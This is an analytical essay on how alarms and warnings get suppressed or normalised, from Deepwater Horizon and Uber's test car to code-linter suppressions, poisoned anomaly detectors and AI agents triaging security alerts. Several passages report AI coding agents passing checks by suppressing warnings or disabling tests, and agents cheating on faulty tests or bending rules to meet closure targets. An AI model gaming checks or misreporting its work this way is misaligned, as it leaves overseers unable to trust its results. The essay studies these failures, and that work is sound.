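Track-circuit problems were setting off thousands of alarms each week, and even 2,000 a week is one every five minutes, day and night. The NTSB found that nobody could have expected controllers to notice the danger or warn either train's operator, given so many routine alarms and the design of the control centre's information system.

The alarms did not cause the crash, but they no longer protected against it. Fewer routine alarms might have helped someone notice the faulty circuit. The Metro already had a more direct way to find the fault, a circuit test that followed a near-crash at Rosslyn station in 2005. According to Tyson, the NTSB found that the Metro had not used the test widely, and that two work crews at the site in the five days before the crash would have found the fault if they had used it.

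### The silent general alarm on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The rig had hundreds of fire and gas alarms and a general alarm that could wake everyone aboard. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited", so the fire and gas detectors would not trigger it automatically. "They did not want people woken up at 3 a.m. from false alarms," he said, according to Fox News.

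Truthdig's *Alarms Were Disabled on Doomed Oil Rig* quotes testimony that Williams had noticed the setting about a year earlier and asked about it. The official investigation is the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* quotes a passage citing Williams's account that inhibiting certain gas detectors was standard practice. The inhibited detectors still reported gas to a control panel, but no alarm sounded.

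Transocean, which owned the rig, said the setting was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010) quotes the company as saying that the individual alarms were in good condition and that staff monitored them from the bridge. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* also defends the practice, arguing that two people on watch on the bridge still received every alarm and that avoiding a "cry wolf" effect was reason enough to inhibit the automatic response.

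This defence is stronger than any the FAA could offer for Guam, because somebody on the rig could still see the alarms. If shower steam sets off a smoke detector, a person on the bridge can check before waking more than a hundred people. But in a real emergency, the same person must interpret many alarms at once and remember to sound the general alarm by hand. The rig's chief mechanic reported that several gas alarms went off that night. The general alarm did not sound, and workers had to warn the crew over the loudspeakers.

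The Coast Guard partly blamed bypassed alarms and automatic shutdown systems for the crew's failure to contain the disaster and for the chaotic evacuation. An automatic shutdown can limit the danger itself, while a general alarm gives people more time to respond. Inhibiting the general alarm did not cause the blowout, but it probably delayed the escape of some crew members. It is unclear how long the delay was or whether it led to any deaths.

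### One second of delay in Uber's test car

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car running Uber's self-driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel, hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

Smart Cities Dive reports that the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A feature called "action suppression" then held back any planned braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it to keep the car from braking or swerving violently in response to false alarms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The software was meant to alert the operator, who would take over, but she began braking only after the car had hit Herzberg.

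The engineers' concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Uber's cars had 37 crashes in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and struck the other vehicle or object in only two of them. These figures do not show how many of the other 35 involved sudden braking.

The delay probably made the impact worse, though it did not create the emergency. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph is 1.2 seconds, or about 21 metres, from a pedestrian. If it brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it will hit the pedestrian at about 10 mph. If it waits one second before braking, it will hit them at about 37 mph. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the benefit of braking immediately would be smaller than this, but the difference could still determine whether the pedestrian survives.

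In this case, the one-second delay used up more than 80 per cent of the remaining time, though the same delay can be harmless when a system detects hazards five seconds ahead. A delay's safety depends on how early the rest of the system detects a hazard, so engineers should recheck the delay whenever detection time changes.

### How long suppressions last in program code

Forgotten suppressions in control rooms are hard to count because one can go unnoticed until an accident or an inspection. Programmers leave better records when they silence warnings from static analysers, which many of them use to check code for likely mistakes without running it. A programmer can hide a warning by adding a short comment to the code, and version-control software usually records who added the comment and when.

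In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 of these suppressions in 46 open-source Python projects, or about one for every 900 lines of code. One project had 3,200 of them, and 14 had none. The count left out warnings that developers had switched off in configuration files, which 26 of the projects used.

Hu and colleagues studied ten projects more closely and found that 952 of 1,873 suppressions, or 50.8 per cent, no longer hid any warning. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another, yapf. Excluding yapf, the overall share was 47 per cent. Sometimes a programmer had fixed the problem but left the suppression in place. Another 99 suppressions stopped working because the analyser's makers had renamed the warning.

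A suppression that hides no warnings now can hide new ones later. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through successive versions of the code and found that 59, about 4 per cent, later hid additional warnings, probably without anyone intending it. Six of the 59 had hidden nothing at some earlier point. One suppression at the top of a file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, one person added the suppression and another made the change that produced the new warnings.

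The number of suppressions generally grew as projects got older. When developers removed a suppression, they usually did so within about a year, and those that lasted longer tended to stay. Some that yapf's developers added in April 2015 were still there in August 2023. Hu and colleagues also examined 23 code changes that removed suppressions. In nine, the developers removed them while changing the code for another reason. In eight, they removed suppressions that had become useless, and in five, they had fixed the underlying problem. All 23 changes had descriptions that mentioned "lint", a common term for this kind of checking, so the sample probably overstates how often people remove suppressions deliberately.

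False alarms explain only some of these decisions. Hu and colleagues examined why developers suppressed 206 warnings in the Python projects and classed 63 of the warnings as false positives. In 100 cases, developers agreed that the warning was correct but chose not to fix the code, mostly because they preferred their own coding conventions. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of 1,425 Java projects, also found that false positives accounted for a minority of suppressions. Many of the others added to technical debt, work that developers postpone even though the delay makes later changes harder.

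Most of these suppressions are much less serious than a blocked altitude warning. In the Python projects, the largest group, 35.5 per cent, concerned coding conventions such as naming, and only 0.5 per cent concerned security weaknesses. Hu and colleagues say that developers should not feel bad about suppressing warnings. Their figures are good evidence that people forget to remove suppressions, but not that the forgotten ones usually do harm.

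People probably forget partly because nothing reminds them. Pylint, the analyser used in these projects, can report useless suppressions, but this option is off by default, and Hu and colleagues knew of no other analyser that had such an option. *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression* (Joelsson, 2025) is a reply to Archie Cobbs's proposal to add a similar check to the Java compiler, which prepares Java code to run. Such a check would find suppressions that hide nothing, but not those that still hide a real problem.

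Some tools also suppress warnings in bulk without leaving a mark in the code. *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), from the manual for the analyser PVS-Studio, describes a team that installs the tool on an old project and receives a large number of warnings. The team can hide all the existing warnings, use the analyser only on new code, and return to the old warnings later. This is a sensible way to start, because the team might otherwise give up on the tool. But like the temporary block at Guam, it depends on somebody returning to what was suppressed.

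### Suppressions by AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and change programs with little human help, often have to pass automated checks. An agent can pass a check by fixing the code, suppressing the warning, or disabling the failing test. A reviewer who sees only that the check passed cannot tell which of these the agent did.

There seems to be no published count of how often agents suppress warnings or disable tests. The nearest evidence is *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which examined 600 code changes that agents had proposed on GitHub and that the projects had rejected. Of these, 99 (17 per cent) failed automated builds or tests. The study does not show how often agents evade these checks. If an agent had disabled a failing test, its change could have passed and been left out of the 99, and if the project had then accepted the change, it would have been left out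 of the 600 as well.

Suppressions could build up quickly even if agents add no more of them per line of code than people do. At the rate Hu and colleagues found in the Python projects, a million lines of new code would contain about 1,100 suppressions. A programmer who finds an old suppression can often ask the person who added it why it is there, but may have nobody to ask if an agent added it without recording a reason.

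To find out whether agents are worse than people, researchers could give both the same programming tasks and count how many warnings each suppresses and how many tests each disables. They would also need to judge whether each change was justified, because a raw count doesn't distinguish silencing a false alarm from hiding a real fault.

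## How self-adjusting detectors come to accept a growing problem

Some detectors keep updating what counts as normal, so an alert can stop without anyone filtering it, relabelling it or raising its threshold. A detector that adjusts to recent readings can come to classify a slowly worsening fault as normal. One that learns from people's past decisions can repeat their mistakes, and may then stop collecting the evidence that would reveal those mistakes.

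### Why detectors adjust

A detector's baseline is the level of a signal that it treats as normal. A fixed baseline goes out of date. Suppose a shop's website has 1,000 visitors an hour in January, and the owner sets an alert at 1,500 to catch unusual surges. If business grows and brings 2,000 visitors an hour by December, the alert will fire every hour. The owner can correct one limit by hand, but a company that tracks thousands of signals can't correct them all this way.

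More complex detectors go out of date too. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* cites a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times at the same industrial test facility. Conditions had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless, and the researchers had to retrain it on the newer data.

### How a moving baseline hides steady growth

A simple way to keep a baseline current is to move it part of the way towards each new reading. If *B* is the baseline before a reading *x*, and *a* is a fraction between 0 and 1, then:

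new baseline = B + a × (x − B)

The detector raises an alert when the gap between the reading and the previous baseline, x − B, is greater than a limit *h*.

Now suppose the signal grows by *d* at every step. From one reading to the next, the gap widens by *d* because the signal has risen, but it also shrinks by the fraction *a* because the baseline has moved:

next gap = (1 − a) × gap + d

The gap stops changing when it equals d/a, because the two effects then cancel out. If the baseline starts level with the signal, the gap climbs towards d/a but never passes it, and after *n* steps it is (d/a) × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ). The detector therefore never raises an alert if d/a is no greater than *h*, which means that growth of up to a × h per step can continue forever without an alert.

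Suppose a program has a memory leak, which means it doesn't release memory it has finished using, so its memory use keeps growing. A detector reads the program's memory use every hour, with *a* set to 0.1 and *h* to 30 megabytes (MB).

| Growth per hour | Gap settles at | First alert | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 10 MB | Never | 100 MB after 100 hours |
| 2.5 MB | 25 MB | Never | 250 MB after 100 hours |
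| 3 MB | 30 MB | Never | 300 MB after 100 hours |
| 4 MB | 40 MB | Hour 14 | 56 MB at the first alert |
| 10 MB | 100 MB | Hour 4 | 40 MB at the first alert |

If the server has 1,000 MB to spare, a leak of 2.5 MB an hour will use it all in 400 hours, and the detector will raise no alert in that time. The danger depends on how much memory is left, but when growth is steady, the gap between each reading and the detector's self-adjusting baseline depends only on how fast memory use is rising. Comparing each reading with a fixed starting level as well would reveal the leak.

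A self-adjusting detector can come to accept even a sudden fault. Suppose memory use jumps by 100 MB and stays there. The detector raises an alert at each of the next 12 readings, but by the thirteenth its baseline has moved close enough to the new level for the alerts to stop. An operator might reasonably conclude that the problem had gone away, although the program is still using the extra 100 MB.

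Designers can prevent this by leaving any reading that triggers an alert out of the baseline. The alerts then continue until somebody responds. But this method doesn't help with the leak of 2.5 MB an hour, because none of its readings triggers an alert. A harmless permanent change will also keep raising alerts until someone resets the baseline.

A slower baseline has a similar drawback. With *a* set to 0.01, the detector would eventually catch any leak faster than 0.3 MB an hour, but after a harmless jump of 100 MB it would raise 120 hourly alerts instead of 12. A team that already receives too many false alarms has a good reason to prefer the faster baseline, even though it misses more slow faults.

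Real readings also fluctuate, so some slow leaks do trigger alerts. If random variation has a standard deviation of 5 MB, the 2.5 MB leak will trigger an alert on about one reading in six once its gap has settled. But an alert that disappears an hour later looks much like a false alarm. A leak of 1 MB an hour would trigger an alert on only about one reading in 20,000.

A self-adjusting detector makes the same mistake as a review team that compares new damage with the last damage it accepted, but the detector can repeat the mistake automatically every hour.

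### Attackers who change what counts as normal

A leak may happen to grow slowly enough to escape detection, but an attacker who knows how a detector adjusts can choose a rate of growth that will escape it. Security researchers call this data poisoning, because the attacker corrupts the data the detector learns from.

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested three poisoning methods on a detector that looks for unusual traffic in large computer networks. They found that the methods could substantially increase an attacker's chance of escaping detection. The group had published some early figures, using traffic from the American research network Abilene, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008).

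The detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of data. It raised an alert when traffic did not fit those patterns. The researchers imagined an attacker who planned to overload one route through the network with traffic. During the week before, the attacker would send meaningless extra traffic, or "chaff", along the same route. When the detector next updated its patterns of normal traffic, they would include large swings on that route.

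Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 per cent of the simulated floods. Chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4 per cent doubled the miss rate, and a 10 per cent increase raised it to 24 per cent. The most effective chaff was heaviest when the route was already busy.

The group also tried a "Boiling Frog" attack that increased the traffic by 5 per cent each week. After three weeks, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. The attacker still needed a fair amount of extra traffic by the end, since three such increases add up to about 16 per cent. But each week looked similar to the one before, which the detector had already used as an example of normal traffic.

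Unlike the memory detector, this one had no single baseline number that an engineer could have watched rise. The chaff worked mainly by making variation look normal, and the attacker did not have to raise the average level by much. Giving the detector more patterns was not enough alone to protect it.

These results are good evidence that gradual change can retrain a detector, but they come from simulated attacks on one kind of detector, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary faults have the same effect. Unlike an attack, a fault isn't designed to retrain the detector, though it might happen to grow in a way that the detector comes to accept as normal.

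*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical bounds on what an attacker can achieve by poisoning a detector that measures how far new data lie from a moving centre of normal data. It finds that poisoning works well if nothing constrains the attacker, but that constraints can make it arbitrarily difficult. The conditions it analyses include limits on how much of the traffic the attacker controls and on the detector's false-alarm rate.

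It is still unclear how well current systems hold up. In their 2026 survey of AI tools that screen security alerts, Ndichu and colleagues found persistent gaps in research on deliberate manipulation and in testing under real working conditions. Few of the 87 core studies they reviewed had evidence from live operations. For tools that filter alerts, they recommend training on older data, testing on newer data and reporting how performance declines over time, which a single accuracy figure from the day of installation would not show.

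### Learning only from the alerts people investigated

Other tools learn from how people resolved earlier alerts and predict which new ones an analyst would dismiss. They can then close those alerts or move them down the list. This saves work, but a team can be confident that it knows whether an alert was real only if somebody investigated it properly.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail decisions to explain the difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases them. Judges don't release people at random, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict poorly for those kept in jail.

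Unknown outcomes are visibly missing from bail records, but alert records often fill them in with a label. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes this practice at the security company Sophos, where analysts place an alert in an investigation if they think it may be a real threat, and any other alert is immediately labeled "benign". Someone who later trains a model on these records can't tell from the label alone whether an analyst established that the alert was harmless or only assumed it.

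Suppose analysts receive 1,000 alerts, investigate the 100 that look most suspicious and find 20 real attacks. The 900 alerts they close include another nine attacks. A model that copied the analysts perfectly would miss nine of the 29 attacks, or 31 per cent, but a test against the analysts' records would show no misses because the model would agree with every label.

Statisticians can often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the cases it underrepresents. If analysts investigate a random tenth of a rule's alerts, each investigated alert can stand for ten. This doesn't work if they investigate none, because they have no cases to weight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail for selectively labelled data, even when the data contain all the relevant information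 the experts had.

They propose filling some of the gaps with decisions that experts make consistently. This makes sense if the experts agree because they are right. But a team that has normalized a warning will also dismiss it consistently, so its agreement would make the mistake look like reliable evidence.

### Automatic closure at Sophos

Sophos monitors the networks of many other organisations, and its AACT system predicts how its analysts would handle each alert. AACT calculates how often those analysts investigated similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers. Similar alerts are those that report the same kind of behaviour or involve the same account, machine or program. AACT combines these rates with other details, such as how recently that type of alert last appeared, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate.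 If the probability is below a set threshold, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it.

In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61 per cent of them. Turcotte and colleagues report that it wrongly closed 1.36 per cent of the alerts that deserved investigation (the false negative rate). To measure this, they sent analysts a sample, across the different alert types, of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed.

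AACT wrongly closed less than one alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the same security event also raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly, so analysts still had a chance to catch it. The total may still have been large. In an earlier part of the study, analysts had investigated 13.5 per cent of 1.2 million alerts. If the same share of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700.

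A more serious problem is that Sophos relied on analysts to identify the misses in the sample, and analysts' decisions had also trained AACT. If analysts wrongly believed that a type of alert was harmless, they would probably dismiss it in the sample too, and it would not count as a miss. The 1.36 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that AACT rarely closes alerts that analysts would investigate, but weaker evidence that it rarely closes real attacks.

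Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that mislabelled alerts are a limitation. AACT completely missed two events, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts, and the errors were reported and corrected only afterwards. Customers report most mislabelled alerts, which gives Sophos a check that does not depend on its own analysts, although customers can report only the mistakes they notice.

The researchers also tested AACT on public data from staged attacks, for which the correct labels were known. AACT removed 95 per cent of the alerts and missed 9 per cent of the malicious ones. A much simpler rule, based only on how often earlier alerts of the same type had been malicious, removed as many alerts and missed 12 per cent of the malicious ones. These miss rates are not directly comparable with the rate in live use, because Sophos had already filtered its live alerts and removed duplicates. The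 researchers also trained AACT on the correct labels, so the test could not show what happens when analysts label alerts wrongly.

Before training a new version of AACT, Sophos removes the alerts that AACT closed. Otherwise, those closures would become evidence that similar alerts were harmless. This step eliminated 728,834 of the 1.2 million alerts in the study. The sampled alerts that analysts review remain available for training, so Sophos still gets some information about the types that AACT usually closes.

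Turcotte and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation a low risk, because an attacker would have to keep imitating harmless activity until analysts labelled it benign. They think a sophisticated attacker would more likely try to avoid raising an alert. That is plausible, but the same mislabelling can happen without an attacker if analysts get used to dismissing a type of alert.

They suggest giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to judgements that several analysts share. This should reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but not of a habit that the whole team has picked up. Wei and colleagues also warn that models that learn from past triage can cope poorly with new patterns and need people to continually maintain a large history of decisions.

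### Drug warnings that doctors usually override

Hospitals face a similar choice about software that warns doctors when a prescription may be unsafe. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* cites reports that doctors override about 90 to 95 per cent of medication alerts. More than half of the overrides are because doctors consider the alert clinically irrelevant. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, describes models that learn how each prescriber responds and suppress alerts accordingly. Single-site studies have shown that this is feasible.

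The risk depends on what the model hides. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to cut low-value reminders about shingles vaccination. If it hides a useful reminder, the doctor can usually offer the vaccine at a later visit, but hiding a warning about a severe drug allergy may harm the patient before anyone can correct the mistake.

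Overrides are also an unreliable guide to which warnings matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* checked medication alerts against patients' medical records and found that only 7.3 per cent were clinically appropriate. That supports hiding many alerts. But doctors responded inappropriately to 6 per cent of all alerts, and nearly two-thirds of those alerts were appropriate. Doctors therefore mishandled about four of every seven appropriate alerts. The researchers suggest that doctors saw so many inappropriate alerts that overriding them became a habit.

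A model trained to predict overrides would probably learn to hide many of the alerts those doctors should have heeded. If the hospital then tested the model against past overrides, it would count hiding those alerts as a success. To count the misses properly, someone would have to review patients' records, as these researchers did, and judge whether each hidden alert was appropriate.

The habit of overriding alerts can also change while a model is learning from it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large academic medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3 per cent of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013, so the share they accepted fell from 16.7 to 12.4 per cent. A hospital that hid any type of alert doctors accepted less than 15 per cent of the time would have shown these alerts in 2004 and hidden them in 2013. Hiding them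 might have been right if they had become less relevant, but it would have been dangerous if doctors had merely become more used to dismissing them, and the override rate doesn't show which happened.

Adapting warnings to each prescriber could make matters worse. The model would be most likely to hide warnings from a doctor who dismisses every one without reading it, and that doctor might be the person who most needs to see them.

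### How a small error becomes permanent

Errors in past decisions can grow once a tool starts acting on those decisions. Suppose a security team receives 100 alerts of one type each month, and six are real attacks. The analysts recognise four and mistakenly mark the other two as benign. The team's tool automatically closes all alerts of a given type if less than 5 per cent of them have been recorded as real. The recorded share is 4 per cent, so from the second month the tool closes every alert of this type.

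| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 12, if attacks increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Real attacks | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Attacks the team records | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks the team misses | 2 | 6 | 20 |

If the analysts had recorded all six attacks, the type would have stayed open. Their two mistakes led the tool to hide every later attack of this type, including the increase in month 12. From the second month on, the records contain no real attacks of this type, so the decision to close it looks correct.

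If the tool counts its own closures as benign, the recorded share of alerts that are attacks falls to 0.4 per cent after ten months. Leaving the closures out, as Sophos does when it trains AACT, prevents this false confidence from building up. But the recorded share then stays at 4 per cent, and the tool keeps closing alerts of that type. Random audits could supply new evidence, but reviewers who made the same mistakes as the original analysts would again arrive at about 4 per cent.

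The loop can start even if analysts never make a mistake. Suppose 6 per cent of alerts are real on average, but the number varies by chance from month to month. In any month, there is about a 28 per cent chance that four or fewer of the 100 alerts will be real. If the tool checks only the latest month, one such month is enough for it to close the type.

A tool that wrongly keeps a type open wastes analysts' time but continues to collect evidence that could correct the error, whereas a tool that wrongly closes a type stops collecting that evidence. In this example, the tool has about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.72¹⁰) of closing the type within ten months, even though every label the analysts recorded was correct.

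## How AI agents that triage alerts can come to dismiss real ones

A classifier trained on past decisions closes an alert because analysts usually closed similar ones. An AI agent built on a language model can search an organisation's logs for evidence about the alert, which might keep it from repeating a team's old habits. But in tests, many of these agents have dismissed a third or more of the real attacks. The usual performance targets for triage can also make the agents that dismiss the most alerts look the best.

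### How an agent handles an alert

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, describe a simple agent that works in four steps:

1. A program takes in the alert and runs a fixed query on the network logs, which counts recent events and lists the most common warnings and addresses.
2. A language model reads the alert and these results and decides what to look for. It can choose up to four ready-made queries, write one of its own and search other logs for keywords.
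3. A second call to the model condenses the findings into a summary.
4. A third call reads only the summary and labels the alert malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for more investigation. The agent can repeat the process once.

In a working security centre, a malicious verdict would normally escalate the alert and a benign one would close it. The agent can make a mistake before it reaches the verdict. If it searches the wrong logs, it may find no trace of a real attack, and if the summary omits a trace, the agent can't consider it when deciding the verdict. NASA's top reviewers were in a similar position in February 1985, when the chart they received left out temperature.

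Eilertsen and colleagues found that this procedure made the models' verdicts significantly more accurate. But they used only two half-hour sets of logs from a single web server, one recorded during an attack and the other outside it. Their results don't show how well an agent would handle the long, mixed stream of alerts in a security centre.

### Missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH

ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closer to that. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including one attack campaign, through a working log-search system. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. An agent received one alert at a time, chose its own searches, and then escalated or dismissed the alert without seeing the correct answer.

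The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They then tested their own design, AIDA. They published some of the results as rates, and the counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Approach | How the agent works | Attack alerts dismissed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides | 91 (40%) | 1 |
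| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Answers its own checking questions, then revises | 158 (70%) | 69 |
| AIDA | Separates investigation, challenge and judgement | 7 (3%) | 12 |

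An agent can score well on some measures and still miss many attacks. Direct-Prompt needlessly escalated one alert in four days and got 93 per cent of all its decisions right, yet it dismissed two-fifths of the attack alerts. Even an agent that dismissed every alert would have been right 82 per cent of the time. More computing did not help. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and did far worse.

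Direct-Prompt dismissed 40 per cent of the attack alerts, but the attackers might still have been caught, because all 225 alerts came from the same campaign and analysts would have received 134 of them. The risk of missing an attack is greater when it raises only one or two alerts. The sample also provides little evidence about most kinds of attack, since 220 of the 225 alerts came from attackers scanning a website for hidden pages or weak points.

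### Why the agents closed real alerts

Tsegai and colleagues examined all 6,235 investigations by the first five designs. Agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search did. About a third of the five designs' wrong dismissals (211 of 602) followed investigations that found no records.

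A search that finds nothing is usually weak evidence that an alert is harmless. About 18 per cent of the alerts in the sample were real. Suppose a search finds traces of half of the real attacks and never finds anything suspicious behind a harmless alert. An empty result then lowers the chance of an attack from 18 to about 10 per cent, which is still far too high to close the alert without another look.

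Having an agent check its own decisions made them less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine's errors mostly came from changing dismissals to escalations, whereas Chain-of-Verification often changed escalations to dismissals. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted information it already had.

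The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a person would review only the escalated ones. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Agents may have escalated alerts because they found something, so this doesn't prove that more searching would have changed the dismissals. But the evidence was often available. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs, while the best single design escalated only 134.

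### A design that makes dismissal harder

In AIDA, one model investigates the alert and proposes a decision. A second model, which sees the evidence but not the first model's private reasoning, challenges the proposal. A third then decides or asks for more evidence. The first model is instructed to "treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision" and warned that a search that finds nothing does not show that an alert is harmless.

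In one case, an email account had seven successful logins within three minutes, and the investigator wanted to escalate the alert. The challenger pointed out that the logins all came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as would happen if an email program were reconnecting. The judge agreed and correctly closed the alert.

AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other designs, but nearly all of the extra alerts were real. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the cheapest design.

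The drop in missed attacks more likely came from how the investigator searched and what its instructions said than from the debate between the models. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the investigator had proposed to escalate, so none of these reversals prevented a missed attack. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator working alone missed four, as many as the full team.

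Those instructions suited the test unusually well. They include a note that an alert may contain the only sign that an attacker is scanning a system, and almost all the attack alerts in the test came from scanning. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted AIDA on 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording with a wider range of attacks, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. Results also depend on the choice of model. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the same design missed 49 of 54 attack alerts.

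### What other tests count

GPT-4.1 was well over a year old when ALERT-BENCH appeared, but at least one newer model has also dismissed real alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested Google's Gemini 4 in a simulated company network. Before the model saw any alerts, the detection software had caught 39 attacks and was raising about 33 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to about three a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, or 31 per cent. A smaller Google model closed every alert for 17 attacks.

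Canale counted an attack as lost only when no alert about it remained open, which is a better measure of harm than the number of alerts dismissed. Gemini 4 did better in a system with improved detection and a fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. It lost none of the 25 attacks whose outcome depended on its verdict across three simulated periods, then four of 23 in three new periods.

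Other evaluations make missed alerts harder to see. Wei and colleagues report that dividing triage among several agents reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9 to 14.2 per cent but increased the time per alert from 45 seconds to about two and a half minutes. They don't give a separate miss rate, but report a score of 0.78 for recognising alerts that need action, which combines missed alerts and needless escalations. That score alone can't distinguish a system that misses nothing but escalates needlessly in 36 per cent of its escalations from one that misses much more but has a smaller share of needless escalations.

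*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose models are trained to make as few errors as possible within limits on time and reasoning length, with no extra penalty for missing an attack. The paper reports 94.2 per cent accuracy in grading risk and a 40.6 per cent cut in processing time. Neither figure measures how many serious attacks the system would grade as minor.

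*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) does report misses, but its test used only six invented alerts. The agent caught every real one, simple rules caught 75 per cent, and the simulated time per alert fell from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes. With only six alerts in total, 75 per cent must mean three of four real ones, so the agent caught just one more than the rules did.

### How targets favour dismissal

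Security teams often judge triage by how many alerts it closes, how quickly it resolves them and how few false alarms reach analysts. An agent can improve all three measures by closing real alerts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed | 880 (88%) | 970 (97%) |
| Average time per alert | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 101 | 20 |
| Real alerts dismissed | 1 | 10 |

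Agent B looks better in every row except the last. Even in a test with known answers, it would be more accurate, with 97 per cent of its decisions correct against about 90 per cent for Agent A.

Agent B sends analysts 90 fewer escalations but misses nine more real alerts. If each escalation takes an hour and costs $83, as Casoria and colleagues estimated for a high-severity alert, Agent B saves about $7,500. It is the better choice only if a missed real alert costs less than about $830 on average. Missing nuisance software on a spare laptop might cost less than that, but missing the theft of customer records would cost more.

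A company can learn about the first three rows of the table the same day, but it may learn about the last only when an attack causes visible damage, perhaps months later. Even then, it may never connect the damage with an alert the agent closed.

A target can have this effect even if the agent doesn't know about it. Suppose a company tries a new version of its agent every month and keeps it if it closes more alerts than the last. If each version it keeps also misses slightly more attacks, the misses will compound, as the damage that NASA accepted did. The agents' training and instructions wouldn't have to mention closure rates, so someone who looked there for the cause would find nothing.

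An agent may break rules to meet a target that its instructions only mention. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents pairs of tasks that differ only in wording. One version orders the agent to achieve a result, and the other says that a good result matters or will be rewarded. An agent that breaks a rule only in the first version may be obeying too literally, but one that breaks it in both doesn't need an order to take a shortcut. For triage, the two versions could be "close at least 90 per cent of these alerts" and "this team is judged on its closure rate".

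One sentence about how work is judged can change how often AI agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The rules told them not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. When agents also read that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group without that sentence. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second group also had an empty record of teammates' work, but agents working alone without the sentence cheated about as rarely.

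### When training rewards the wrong decision

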